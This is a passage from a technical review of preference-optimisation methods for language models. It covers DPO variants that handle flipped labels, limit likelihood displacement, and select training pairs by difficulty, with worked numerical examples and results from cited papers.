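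RE-PO reverses labels only from annotators it judges to be wrong more often than right. The gradient weight is w − σ(m), which is positive at every margin when η is above one half. The log-odds of w equal m + log(η/(1 − η)), so at η = 0.9 the mixed loss always has its minimum 2.2 above the current margin, in the direction of the recorded label. *RE-PO* says that a very low w makes the reversed loss dominate and reverses the update, but this cannot happen when η is above one half. For all other annotators, the update matches that of Chowdhury and colleagues' exact flipped-label loss, with ε = 1 − η. RE-PO shrinks the influence of a strongly contradicted pair and estimates the error rate during training, so in practice it has as much in common with the second view as with the third.

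On MultiPref, which was labelled by 227 annotators, RE-PO raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 28.8% to 31.8% for a Mistral model and from 36.7% to 41.1% for a Llama model. On data without annotator records, where it treated all labels as coming from one person, the gains were 7.0 and 3.3 points respectively. The gains were not consistently larger with annotator records, but the datasets also differed, so a fair test would train on MultiPref with and without the records.

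The 7.0-point gain also depended on the initial reliability setting. The Mistral model reached 35.5% with a setting of 0.9, but only about 31% with 0.99, 0.75 or 0.55. DPO reached 28.5%.

### Using a few clean pairs

A developer who can afford to check a small number of labels has firmer evidence. Kong, Xu and colleagues, in *Perplexity-aware Correction for Robust Alignment with Noisy Preferences* (2024), start from about 50 verified pairs. Their method, PerpCorrect, uses perplexity, a measure of how improbable a model finds a text, averaged over its tokens. For each pair they compute

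log perplexity(chosen) − log perplexity(rejected).

A high value means that the model predicts the rejected response better than the chosen one, which suggests that the pair's labels are flipped. Before any preference training, this difference doesn't separate flipped pairs from correct ones. Kong and colleagues therefore use DPO to train a surrogate, a separate copy of the model, on the verified pairs, and the values for the two groups then begin to diverge.

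PerpCorrect then fits two bell curves to the differences, one for correct pairs and its mirror image for flipped ones. The surrogate trains next on the pairs at the two extremes, which are the safest to classify, with the suspected flips reversed. The cycle repeats with a larger share of the data each time. Finally, PerpCorrect reverses every pair beyond the point where the curves cross, and ordinary training starts on the repaired dataset. The overlap between the curves gives an estimate of how many wrong labels remain.

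With 40% of labels flipped, Llama2-7B trained with this method reached 94.9% reward accuracy on the Golden HH dataset, compared with 53.2% for DPO and 90.5% for rDPO. In another test at the same flip rate, accuracy rose from 81.4% with ten verified pairs to 95.4% with fifty, and barely improved with more.

Golden HH is probably an easy case. *PLC-DPO* notes that the dataset's builders replaced the preferred responses in the Helpful and Harmless dialogues with better generated ones. If these responses have a recognisable style, fifty examples may be enough to learn it, and a flipped pair can then be detected because the response labelled as chosen has the wrong style. On OASST1, a collection of conversations with assistants, a smaller model reached 68.5% accuracy with PerpCorrect and 52.4% with DPO at the same flip rate. The gain was still large, but accuracy was far lower than on Golden HH.

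The method also takes a lot of compute. The surrogate is as large as the final model, and Kong and colleagues train it several times, recomputing perplexities for the whole dataset in each round.

### Learning the weights from reworded prompts

*Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels*, from July 2026, does not need verified labels. For each pair, a small network takes two numbers, the margin and the sum of the two responses' implicit rewards, and outputs a weight between 0 and 1 for that pair's DPO loss.

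To train this network, the researchers make a trial update to the language model with the current pair weights, then test it on prompts reworded by translating them into Chinese and back into English. The responses stay the same, so the model should rank them as it did under the original wording. If the model's confidence in its original preference is at least 60%, that preference becomes the target for the reworded prompt. The weighting network learns to give more weight to training pairs whose updates improve this consistency.

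The learned weights did separate flipped pairs from the rest, though less and less as errors became more common.

| Dataset and flip rate | Mean weight, unflipped | Mean weight, flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 20% | 0.72 | 0.33 |
| Summaries, 30% | 0.69 | 0.39 |
| Summaries, 40% | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| Dialogues, 20% | 0.54 | 0.39 |
| Dialogues, 30% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Dialogues, 40% | 0.52 | 0.50 |

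In the last row, the network barely distinguishes the two groups, but the trained model beat DPO in 41% of comparisons and lost in 17%. Some of the benefit must therefore come from something other than recognising flipped pairs.

One experiment replaced the learned weight with a fixed σ(m). Combined with DPO's own gradient weight, this gives σ(m)σ(−m), the same shape as Dr. DPO's default, and the fixed version's win rates were within 3.3 points of Dr. DPO's in all six settings. The learned weights did better than the fixed ones in five of the six, by up to 12 points. A version that trained the weighting network on clean labels instead of reworded prompts did better in two settings and worse in four.

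A model's preferences can be consistent without being correct. A model that has mistakenly learned to prefer short answers will prefer them under either wording, so its mistaken preferences will also pass the check.

### Can a margin tell a wrong label from a hard one?

All these methods assume that a model behaves differently on wrongly labelled pairs than on correctly labelled pairs that are hard to learn. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter-If You Train Them Right* (2026) gives a reason to doubt this. In its experiments, DPO trained on 5,000 pairs with small gaps in quality learned more slowly, ranked fewer pairs correctly and reached smaller margins than DPO trained on 5,000 with large gaps. A correctly labelled pair with a small gap can therefore be mistaken for a wrongly labelled one.

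*PLC-DPO* reports that, with 20% of labels flipped, q_flip detected the flips with an AUROC of 0.731. A randomly chosen flipped pair therefore had a higher q_flip than a randomly chosen unmodified one 73.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

If the scores of the two groups follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.731 puts their centres 0.87 standard deviations apart. The table shows what would then happen if a developer reversed every pair scoring above a given threshold in a dataset of 1,000 pairs, 200 of them flipped.

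| Share of correct pairs reversed | Flips corrected | Flips missed | Correct pairs reversed | Wrong labels afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 134 | 66 | 265 | 331 |
| 10% | 68 | 132 | 80 | 212 |
| 5% | 44 | 156 | 40 | 196 |
| 2% | 25 | 175 | 17 | 192 |

A threshold that catches two thirds of the flips would raise the number of wrong labels from 200 to 331, because correct pairs outnumber flipped ones four to one. The best threshold, in the last row, removes only eight errors.

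PLC-DPO avoids this problem by not using a threshold. Its average q_flip was 0.473 on flipped pairs and 0.197 on the others, which still received about 62% of all the flip weight because there are so many of them. But at 0.473 the forward and reversed losses nearly cancel, while at 0.197 the forward loss still clearly outweighs the reversed one. If we ignore the tie state and the gate, the wrong push from the 200 flipped pairs falls at the start of training from 200 units to 11, and the correct push from the other 800 falls from 800 to 485. On these figures, the method works mainly by removing most of the flipped pairs' influence, but it also loses a good deal of correct signal.

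The AUROC may understate how well PLC-DPO finds real errors, because some of the unmodified labels were already wrong. If 10% of them were wrong, and those errors were as easy to detect as the added ones, the true AUROC would be about 0.79. On 8,000 held-out pairs with no added flips, a separate reward model disagreed with 22.9% of the labels, and q_flip predicted those disagreements with an AUROC of 0.779. The same reward model was the judge for most of the paper's win rates, so this is not independent proof that the labels were wrong.

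When an outside score disagrees with a human label, the disagreement alone doesn't show which is right. In *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis* (2025), automatic scores agreed with human annotators on about 68% of 5,200 pairs. On the pairs where they disagreed, training on the scores gave better results than training on the human labels. Many of those labels may have been mistakes, or the scores may have suited the evaluation better.

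Detection was much worse when the errors fell on what *PLC-DPO* calls hard pairs. At a flip rate of 20% the AUROC was 0.493, no better than guessing. At 5% it was 0.293, so flipped pairs usually looked less suspicious than unmodified ones, possibly because the model's ranking already tended to contradict the original labels and flipping made them match. The paper emphasises that average q_flip rose from 0.265 to 0.470 as the flip rate went from 5% to 30%. Much of that rise came from unflipped pairs, whose average went from 0.275 to 0.434.

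### When the model confirms its own mistakes

A method that uses the model's current predictions to judge labels can make an early error last. Suppose a correctly labelled pair happens to have a low margin soon after training starts. The method reverses the pair, training lowers the pair's margin under its original label, and the pair then looks even more likely to be mislabelled.

PLC-DPO's formula limits how far training can push a single pair towards the reversed label. Ordinary DPO always keeps at least 15% of the weight in the mixture, so γC q_flip cannot exceed 0.85, and below a margin of −1.73 training pushes the pair back towards its recorded label. The margin of a pair reversed by mistake therefore won't fall without limit, but it can still settle below zero, where the model prefers the wrong response.

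The warm-up, the gate and the fixed treatment of the weights are meant to prevent hasty reversals. In one run, the first fifth of training accounted for only 1.9% of the total correction. To test for self-confirmation, the researchers extended the warm-up from 7% to 30% of training on data with 20% of labels flipped. The AUROC hardly changed, from 0.731 to 0.734, so early mistakes were apparently not what limited detection. The average win rate rose from 71.0% to 73.6%.

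That test is reassuring about random flips, which don't teach the model a consistent bias. Errors with a common cause are more dangerous. If annotators often favour short answers by mistake, as in the length-based flips of Cho and colleagues, the model may learn to prefer brevity during the warm-up. Correct labels that favour a longer answer will then have low margins, and the method will start reversing them. A longer warm-up would only give the model more time to learn the bias. *PLC-DPO* acknowledges that its evidence may also be unreliable when the policy and the reference policy share systematic errors.

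RE-PO has the same weakness. Its proof that the estimated reliabilities converge to the true ones assumes that the model's preference probabilities are already correct. In a test with a small model and deliberately flipped labels, the estimates tracked the true reliabilities closely. But *RE-PO* warns that a badly misaligned starting model could give wrong labels high confidence, and all its main experiments started from models already trained to follow instructions.

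Breaking the loop requires evidence from outside it. PerpCorrect gets this from its verified pairs, although its later rounds also train on the surrogate's own corrections. *Learning from Noisy Preferences* (2026) applies a similar idea to image generators, training first on pairs where the aspects of quality agree, then using the resulting model to relabel pairs where they conflict. The quality of the initial trusted pairs matters more than their number, because a bias in them would pass into every later correction.

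## Fourth view: restrain the push against rejected responses

The methods described so far guard against labels that may be wrong, but supporters of a fourth view argue that DPO can damage a model even when every label is right. In likelihood displacement, the preferred and rejected responses both become less probable while the margin between them grows. The probabilities of all possible responses add up to 1, so the probability these two lose goes to responses that no annotator compared. Limits on high-loss pairs offer little protection, because the damage can continue after the model ranks a pair correctly and the pair's loss is low.

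### Where the removed probability goes

A language model gives every candidate next token a score and turns the scores into probabilities with a softmax, so changing one score changes every probability. A gradient step of size η against a token with probability p lowers that token's score by η(1 − p). It also raises the score of every other token by η times that other token's own probability, so the score of the most probable of them rises the most.

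Suppose there are four options and η is 1.

| Option | Before | After a push against D | After a push against A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 80.6% | 60.0% |
| B | 15% | 10.0% | 20.2% |
| C | 14% | 9.2% | 18.6% |
| D | 1% | 0.2% | 1.2% |

Pushing against D lowers its probability by only 0.8 points but raises A's by 10.6 points, nearly all of which come from B and C. If B is the chosen response, it loses a third of its probability. Pushing against A, the most probable option, avoids this harm because all the other options gain.

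The first case is the squeezing effect, which Yi Ren and Danica Sutherland identified in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*. According to Mouiche and Bahi, Ren and Sutherland found it even in multiclass logistic regression, a simple classifier, so it is not specific to language models. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) reports that in DPO the effect lowers the probability of every response except the one the model is most confident in.

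Squeezing is worst when the model already gives the rejected response a very low probability. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), a study of models that handle images and text, calls such responses easy negatives. Their loss is small, but the gradient from the rejected side can remain disproportionately large. Preference datasets contain many easy negatives because people or other models wrote the responses. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) gives this as a reason why DPO often works better on responses sampled from the model itself, which tend to have a higher probability under that model.

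DPO also raises the chosen response, which should help. If both responses were single tokens and the model could adjust each score separately, the two pushes would cancel on every token except those two. With B chosen and D rejected, a step of the same size would raise B from 15% to 33%. This cancellation breaks down in a real model for two reasons. Long responses diverge after a few tokens, and from then on DPO pushes down each rejected token in a context where it raises no chosen token. The scores also share parameters, so the model cannot change one without changing others.

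### How preferring "No" can produce "Yes"

Shared parameters can lower the chosen response's probability even when both responses are one token long. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) traces this likelihood displacement to the vectors from which a model computes its scores. The network turns the prompt into a hidden-state vector h, and each token has its own vector, called an unembedding. A token's score is the dot product of h and the token's unembedding. DPO moves h in the direction of the chosen token's unembedding minus the rejected token's.

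In an invented two-dimensional example, "No" has the unembedding (−1, 0), "Never" has (−2, 1) and "Yes" has (1, 0), and h starts at (−2, −3). "No" is the preferred response and "Never" is the rejected one, so each training step adds (−1, 0) − (−2, 1) = (1, −1) to h. This lowers the score of "No" by 1 and "Never" by 3, and raises the score of "Yes" by 1.

| Steps | "No" (chosen) | "Never" (rejected) | "Yes" | Log-odds of "No" against "Never" |
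|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72% | 27% | 1% | 1 |
| 1 | 84% | 4% | 11% | 3 |
| 2 | 50% | 0.3% | 50% | 5 |
| 3 | 12% | 0.01% | 88% | 7 |

DPO widens the gap between the two labelled answers at every step, as it is designed to. But "Never" is a stronger form of "No", so training the model away from "Never" eventually moves it to "Yes". With β at 0.1, the margin after three steps is only 0.6 and the gradient weight is still 0.35, so training would continue.

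Razin and colleagues saw the same thing in real models. They trained each model with DPO on a single prompt asking whether it agreed with a statement. When they trained OLMo-1B, a small open model, to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained. Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes" moved probability to "Maybe", "No" and "Never". They report the largest fall at any point in training, averaged over ten runs, so the figures may overstate the loss in a finished model.

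Displacement is not always harmful. Llama-3-8B's probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03 when the rejected answer was "No", but the tokens that gained probability were variants such as lower-case "yes". Razin and colleagues call this benign, and call displacement "catastrophic" only when the probability moves to much worse responses. They also found displacement with IPO, so a finite target for the margin does not prevent it.

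### Why near-identical responses make it worse

Let a be the gradient of the chosen response's log-probability and b that of the rejected response. To a first approximation, a DPO step changes the chosen log-probability in proportion to

‖a‖² − a · b.

The first term comes from making the chosen response more likely, and the second from making the rejected response less likely. If b is k times as long as a and the cosine of the angle between them is c, the chosen response becomes less likely whenever kc exceeds 1. For very similar responses, with a cosine of 0.9, this happens when b is just over 11% longer than a. With a cosine of 0.3, b has to be more than three times as long as a.

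Unlikely tokens have larger gradients. The gradient of a token's log-probability with respect to the scores has a total size of 2(1 − p), where p is the token's probability. This is 0.2 for a token with a probability of 90% and 1.8 for one with a probability of 10%. The chosen response is therefore most at risk when the model already gives it a high probability and gives the rejected response a low one.

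When the two responses are near-copies, the bracketed term in the DPO gradient is also small, so one step on the pair does little. But the margin then grows slowly, so the gradient weight stays near a half and small steps in the wrong direction can accumulate.

Razin and colleagues turned this comparison into a score for each pair, the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES). Let S₊ be the sum of the hidden states at each token of the chosen response, and S₋ the same sum for the rejected one. Then

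CHES = S₊ · S₋ − ‖S₊‖²,

which is the expression above with hidden states in place of gradients and the sign reversed. A high score marks a pair likely to lower its own chosen response. On two common preference datasets, CHES identified the pairs that contributed most to displacement, while other measures of similarity did not.

They also tested the CHES score on a safety task. Preference training meant to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct refuse unsafe requests instead cut its refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%, because probability moved from the preferred refusals to harmful answers. Removing the pairs with high CHES scores prevented this more effectively than adding a loss term that directly raises the chosen response's probability. This is the clearest case for the fourth view, since the labels favoured refusal and the model still became more likely to comply.

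### How Gate-DPO works

Mouiche and Bahi's method, Gate-DPO, weakens the push against a rejected response once that response has become improbable. It first measures how probable the response is, in one of two ways. The sequence-level statistic is the geometric mean of its token probabilities,

s = exp(mean of log p_t),

where p_t is the probability of token t given the text before it. The token-level statistic is the 10% quantile of the same probabilities, which can reveal a few very unlikely tokens that the average hides. Either way, the response gets a single number, which then sets the gate:

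g = σ(α(s − τ)).

g equals one half when s equals the threshold τ, and α sets how sharply g changes around that point. At the sequence-level defaults, τ = 0.10 and α = 50, g is 0.92 for a response with s = 0.15 and 0.08 for one with s = 0.05. Since s cannot go below 0, g cannot go below σ(−ατ), which is 0.007 for the sequence-level gate. For the token-level gate, with τ = 0.005, this minimum is 0.438, so a substantial part of the push against the rejected response always remains.

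The gate multiplies the rejected response's term in the margin:

L = −log σ(β[r₊ − g r₋]),

where r₊ and r₋ are the changes in the chosen and rejected log-probabilities since the start of training. The gradient calculation treats g as a constant.

This makes the push against the rejected response g times the push towards the chosen one, whereas in DPO the two are equal. It also makes the gradient weight shrink more slowly, because the fall in the rejected response's probability adds less to the margin, so the chosen response's probability keeps rising for longer.

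Suppose β is 0.1, the chosen log-probability has fallen by 5 and the rejected one by 35. The DPO margin is 3, and both pushes have a weight of 0.047. With g at 0.2, the gated margin is 0.2, so the chosen response gets a weight of 0.45 and the rejected one 0.09. The push against the rejected response is stronger here than under DPO. The gate changes the balance between the two pushes, but it only sometimes makes the push against the rejected response weaker than under DPO.

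### What the gate changed

Mouiche and Bahi trained Pythia-410M, a very small open model, on about 5,000 pairs from the Helpful and Harmless dialogues. The table shows average changes in log-probability relative to the starting model. The gap in the first column is the margin before multiplying by β.

| Method | Gap between chosen and rejected | Chosen | Unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +14.45 | −11.90 | −27.55 |
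| Extended supervised training, then DPO | +8.86 | −12.20 | −20.27 |
| IPO | +8.48 | −0.95 | −7.82 |
| Cal-DPO | +7.77 | +1.03 | −3.02 |
| Gate-DPO, sequence level | +8.48 | +1.17 | −1.42 |
| Gate-DPO, token level | +8.90 | +1.30 | −3.86 |

Under DPO, the average chosen response became about 150,000 times less probable. For a 100-token response, that is an 11% fall in probability per token. The log-probability of the model's most probable outputs rose by 5.85, as expected from the squeezing effect. With the gate, the chosen responses became slightly more probable.

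The second row shows the results of extra supervised training that makes rejected responses less improbable before DPO begins. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, the source of this remedy, reports that it slows the decay of other responses. The smaller loss on unrelated text is consistent with that, but the remedy did not help the chosen responses here. Cal-DPO, which pulls the reward of each response towards a fixed target, helped the chosen responses almost as much as the gate did. The gate is therefore not the only way to stop the fall, and a separate finite target for each response may be enough.

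The size of the benefit is uncertain. In a separate test of the threshold, with the same model, dataset and amount of training, DPO lowered the chosen log-probability by only 4.84 and the sequence-level gate raised it by 3.50. The drop under DPO also varies between models, and on the same dialogues it was 6.24 in Qwen1.5-7B but only 0.06 in LLaMA-7B. The gate raised the chosen log-probability in all eight combinations of model and dataset.

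The fall in the last column shows that training changes the probability of text very different from the two labelled responses. It doesn't show that answers are getting worse, because the unrelated text includes shuffled words and sentences that have nothing to do with the prompt, and a good model should give these a low probability.

Mouiche and Bahi compared actual answers on only 30 prompts, which they reused across all 32 comparisons. Two language-model judges preferred the gated version in every comparison, with win rates from 52.0% to 68.7%. However, the protocol describes 60 forced choices per comparison, which cannot yield exactly 52.0% or 68.7%. Both the gated and ungated Pythia models often repeated themselves.

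### Does a smaller margin mean weaker learning?

Training widened the gap by 8.48 to 8.90 with the gate, compared with 14.45 without it. Mouiche and Bahi argue that this difference alone does not show that the gate only made DPO learn less, as a shorter training run would, because models can reach the same gap in different ways. IPO and the sequence-level gate both widened the gap by 8.48, but the probability of the chosen response fell under IPO and rose under the gate.

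The reply is correct but incomplete, because the smaller gap does come from weaker suppression of the rejected response. The rejected log-probability fell by 26.35 under DPO and by 7.31 under the sequence-level gate. This difference of about 19 has no noticeable effect if the model was never going to write the response anyway. When the model writes the response often, the gate stays close to 1 and leaves the push almost unchanged until the response becomes rare.

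Pushing down improbable responses may teach the model something useful. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) separates DPO's upward and downward pushes and finds that, later in training, the downward push shapes the model's behaviour outside the training distribution. It suggests this may help explain why DPO generalises better than supervised fine-tuning. As training lowers the probabilities of rejected responses, Gate-DPO restrains the push against more of them, so it may remove the push just when it starts to help. Mouiche and Bahi did not test whether it does.

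Strong gating can also make the rejected response more probable. Training that raises the probability of the chosen response also raises that of similar responses, and the weakened push against the rejected response may not offset this. In LLaMA-7B, where DPO had caused little damage, the token-level gate raised the rejected response's log-probability by 0.08, and by 2.17 when the gate was applied after extended supervised training.

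### Bounding the rejected term

Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, propose Bounded-DPO, which replaces the current probability of the rejected response with a mixture:

λπ(rejected) + (1 − λ)π_ref(rejected).

At the recommended λ of 0.5, this mixture cannot fall below half the reference probability. Lowering the probability of the rejected response can therefore add at most β ln 2 to the margin, or 0.07 at β = 0.1. Nearly all further increases in the margin have to come from raising the probability of the chosen response.

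Suppose the reference probabilities are 0.4 for the chosen response and 0.1 for the rejected one, and training lowers them to 0.2 and 0.001. The ratio between them rises from 4 to 200, so DPO's loss falls. Under Bounded-DPO, the mixture is 0.0505 and the ratio is 3.96, slightly below the starting value of 4, so the same change slightly raises the loss.

By the same reasoning, if the loss on a pair never rises during training, the chosen response is guaranteed to keep at least 1 − λ times its reference probability, or half of it when λ is 0.5. The proof covers a single pair. With many pairs, the average loss can fall while the loss on some of them rises, and the guarantee no longer holds for those pairs.

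Cho, Oh and colleagues compare this with two simpler fixes. One adds a supervised loss on the chosen response. At common settings, this loss pushes up that response's probability at least ten times as strongly as DPO does, and in their experiment the model moved far from the reference policy. The other, DPO-Positive, adds a penalty when the chosen response's probability falls below its value under the reference policy. This prevented the fall, but in a toy experiment some unlabelled responses still gained probability.

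On IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions, Bounded-DPO scored 27.15 against DPO's 25.25 with a 0.5-billion-parameter model, and 74.28 against 72.73 with a 7-billion-parameter model. Each score comes from a single run on 541 prompts, so chance could account for differences of this size.

### Balancing the two gradients

Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient Imbalance in Direct Preference Optimization*, blame an asymmetry in the loss. Differentiate it with respect to the two probabilities, and the sensitivities have the ratio

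−π(rejected) / π(chosen).

If the chosen response has a probability of 0.4 and the rejected one 0.1, the loss is four times as sensitive to the rejected probability as to the chosen one. One argument is that this makes DPO concentrate on lowering the probability of the rejected response.

However, the asymmetry depends on the choice of variable. The DPO gradient formula shows that the loss is equally sensitive to the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses, in opposite directions. A parameter change moves a small probability less, in proportion to its size, which cancels the fourfold difference. The analysis also assumes that the gradients of different responses are almost perpendicular, which excludes the near-identical pairs for which Razin and colleagues found the problem was worst.

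Their remedy, Balanced-DPO, multiplies the chosen response's term in the margin by λ_w and the rejected one's by 1 − λ_w, where

λ_w = log π(rejected) / [log π(chosen) + log π(rejected)].

If the log-probabilities are −100 for the chosen response and −300 for the rejected one, the chosen term gets a weight of 0.75 and the rejected term 0.25. Log-probabilities add up over tokens, so the weights also depend on length. A short rejected response gets a stronger push than a long one with the same average log-probability per token.

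The method worked better than one would expect from its theory. With a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on a safety dataset, a reward model's helpfulness score rose from −0.69 under DPO to 0.78. A harmfulness score, where lower is better, fell from −1.94 to −4.13. On the Helpful and Harmless dialogues, harmfulness also fell, but helpfulness barely changed.

*Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) offers another explanation: downward pushes grow fastest in directions where the loss curves sharply. It keeps the loss unchanged but modifies the optimiser to use sharpness-aware minimisation, which computes each gradient at a nearby point where the loss is higher. This discourages movement in those directions.

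### Sparing the useful tokens

A rejected answer is rarely wrong from start to finish. A solution to a mathematics problem may contain one wrong number among many correct steps, and DPO lowers the probability of the correct steps along with the error. *GAW-PO* (Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues, 2026) gives each rejected token its own weight to avoid this.

Before training, they compute the gradient of each rejected token's log-probability and take its dot product with two others: the gradient of the chosen response in the same pair, and the average chosen gradient over the whole dataset. The larger result is the token's score s_t. A high score means that lowering this token would also lower something the model should learn. The token's weight is

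w_t = σ(−s_t / max|s|),

where the maximum runs over the tokens of that response. The weights therefore lie between 0.27 and 0.73, so even the most objectionable token gets a weaker push than under DPO.

GAW-PO averaged 41.99% on eleven benchmarks with a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, compared with 41.02% for DPO. But that comparison used a learning rate of 0.00001 for GAW-PO and 0.000002 for DPO. When Dutulescu and colleagues used the higher rate for both methods and varied β, the two behaved similarly at β = 0.1.

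DPO and GAW-PO differed at small β, which allows larger departures from the reference policy. At β = 0.002, DPO lost almost all its ability on the benchmarks, while GAW-PO reached 47.82%, above DPO's best result at any β. Giving every rejected token the same weight of 0.489 reached 45.73%, and random weights reached 44.46%. Most of the improvement therefore came from weakening the push against rejected tokens overall. Choosing which tokens to push against less added about two points over uniform weighting, more than half of them from a single coding benchmark.

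Computing the weights took about 63 GPU-hours, against 40 for one training run, although later runs on the same dataset can reuse them.

The table shows when each method weakens the push against a rejected response, and how weak that push can become relative to the push towards the chosen one.

| Method | When the push weakens | Lowest relative push |
|---|---|---|
| Gate-DPO, sequence level | The response's average token probability is low | 0.7% |
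| Gate-DPO, token level | Its least likely tokens are very improbable | 43.8% |
| Bounded-DPO | Its probability has fallen below the reference value | approaches 0 |
| Balanced-DPO | Its log-probability is lower than the chosen response's | no fixed floor |
| GAW-PO | A token's gradient resembles those of chosen responses | 27% per token |

### What these methods might do to flipped pairs

None of the main experiments with these four methods used deliberately flipped labels. Ma and colleagues come closest by proving that small random errors in the preference probabilities make DPO's updates vary more than those of a balanced loss, but they did not test this.

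The formulas suggest that Gate-DPO gives limited protection against flipped pairs, in which the rejected response is the better one. The model may well assign that response a high probability, and the gate then barely weakens the push against it until its probability has become low. The gate also slows the decline of the gradient weight, so training keeps raising the probability of the worse response for longer.

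On a flipped pair, Bounded-DPO protects the better response sooner, because the push against it fades as soon as its probability drops below the reference value. But the worse response's log-probability must then rise by about 19 before the margin reaches 2 at β = 0.1, and the pair keeps a weight above 0.119 until then. The model might therefore imitate more of the worse response, even though it unlearns less of the better one.

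GAW-PO could help when a pair is mislabelled. If most labels are correct, the average chosen gradient reflects generally good behaviour, so tokens in a wrongly rejected answer may resemble it and receive a lighter penalty. But the upward push on the worse response would stay at full strength.

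## Fifth view: treat close and contested pairs as information

A pair can be hard to label because one answer is only slightly better than the other, or because people want different things. Supporters of a fifth view argue that these labels are information rather than mistakes, and that a method built to remove errors will remove them too. Two answers to a medical question may differ only in one qualification, and a model that never trains on such pairs may not learn when the qualification matters. If 60% of people prefer short answers and 40% prefer long ones, the labels from the 40% show what that part of the population wants.

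Whether close pairs help is an empirical question, and the published results disagree. What DPO does with contested pairs follows largely from its formula.

### Dropping difficult pairs

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, measure a pair's difficulty by its validation loss. They split the dataset in half at random, train a model with DPO on one half, and compute the DPO loss of every pair in the other. They repeat this three times and average the results. This measure is fairly stable. Models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, trained on different samples of the data, learned a set of held-out pairs in much the same order.

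Their method, Selective DPO, trains only on the easiest half of UltraFeedback, a set of about 60,000 pairs rated by a language model. On AlpacaEval 2, the win rate against GPT-4-Turbo rose from 12.5% with DPO to 28.9% with Selective DPO for Mistral-7B, and from 15.5% to 25.3% for Llama-3-8B. The gains were smaller after adjusting for length, from 15.1% to 27.1% for Mistral-7B and from 18.2% to 24.9% for Llama-3-8B.

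Gao, Li and colleagues argue that the difficult pairs are beyond the model's capacity, and that labelling errors are not the main problem. They support this with the finding that larger models could use more of the data. On a smaller dataset, the best share of pairs to train on rose from 64% for a model with 3 billion parameters to 81% for one with 14 billion.

They also reversed the labels of the hardest 40% of pairs, which did not help. This test could have missed many wrong labels, because reversing a whole group helps only if more than half of its labels are wrong. In a better test, they used a reward model to choose individual labels to reverse, and Mistral-7B's win rate rose only from 12.5% to 13.1%.

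Wibisono, Ismail and colleagues, in *Are Easier or Harder Examples Better?*, separate difficulty from labelling error more cleanly. They treat a reward model's scores as the correct preferences and measure a pair's difficulty by the gap between its two scores. Training on pairs with large gaps still gave better results than training on pairs with small ones, particularly for smaller models, and the 20% of pairs with the largest gaps often matched or beat the full dataset. Since the labels in this setup are correct by definition, wrong labels cannot be the whole reason close pairs do worse.

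An ordinary judge's errors probably add to the disadvantage of close pairs. A judge who is wrong by two points can reverse a gap of one point but not a gap of three. *Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following* (2025) compares sets of 5,000 pairs whose scores differ by one point, by two, or by three or more, and reports consistently better results for larger gaps. *Less is More* builds datasets by selecting pairs with large margins, which it measures by combining outside reward scores with DPO's own.

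### Selecting difficult pairs

Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, recommend the opposite. They compute a preference-trained model's margin on every pair, then train a different model on the 10% of pairs with the smallest margins.

Measuring difficulty by validation loss gives the same ranking as measuring it by margin, because the pairs with the highest loss have the lowest margins. Qi and colleagues rank by the signed margin, so pairs with negative margins, where the selecting model scores the rejected response higher, come before pairs with margins near zero. They keep the kind of pair that Gao, Li and colleagues discard, although the two methods take the margin from different models.

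They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO on each selection. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2. The starting model scored 2.6%.

| Dataset | 10% with the smallest margins | Random 10% | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 17.9% | 16.6% | 17.8% |
| Skywork | 20.6% | 19.6% | 18.1% |
| UltraFeedback | 18.4% | 17.5% | 18.4% |
| RLHFlow | 19.9% | 18.6% | 18.7% |

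The paper emphasises that a selected tenth of the data matched or beat the full dataset. A random tenth is a fairer baseline, because it also beat the full dataset on Skywork and nearly matched it on RLHFlow. The selected tenth scored 0.9 to 1.3 points higher than the random tenth on each dataset. The sampling error of a win rate near 18% on 805 prompts is about 1.4 points, so no single gain is convincing, although the selected tenth did better in all four comparisons.

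Training on the tenth of pairs with the largest margins would test this directly, but Qi and colleagues do not report doing so. They compare their method with a baseline they attribute to Gao, Li and colleagues, but they describe it as choosing pairs with large policy margins and low reward-model uncertainty, which is not how Selective DPO works.

Their theoretical argument does not fit their method either. They argue that pairs with a margin near 0 have the largest gradients, provided that margins are not negative, and they call negative margins undesirable. Yet their ranking puts the most negative margins first. The argument also concerns the margins of the model being trained, which all start at 0, whereas the selection uses another model's margins.

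One of their own results suggests that many of the pairs with the very smallest margins are badly labelled. They trained reward models on different fractions of SHP, a set of 385,000 human preferences, and tested them on RewardBench, a benchmark of pairs with known answers. Accuracy was 70.6% with the smallest-margin 10% of pairs but 62.8% with the smallest-margin 5%. Too little data is unlikely to explain the drop, since 5% of SHP is about 19,000 pairs, and a random 6,100 pairs from UltraFeedback were enough to reach 70.2%.

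The best evidence that close pairs teach fine distinctions comes from Chat-Hard, the part of the same benchmark with responses that are difficult to tell apart. There, a reward model trained on the smallest-margin tenth of Skywork scored 77.9%, compared with 68.9% for one trained on all the pairs and 64.3% for one trained on a random tenth. The smallest-margin tenth also beat the full data on SHP and UltraFeedback, but not on RLHFlow. But on the reasoning part of the benchmark, the model trained on the Skywork selection scored only 61.4%, compared with 83.5% for the one trained on all the pairs.

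### Keeping close pairs but training on them differently

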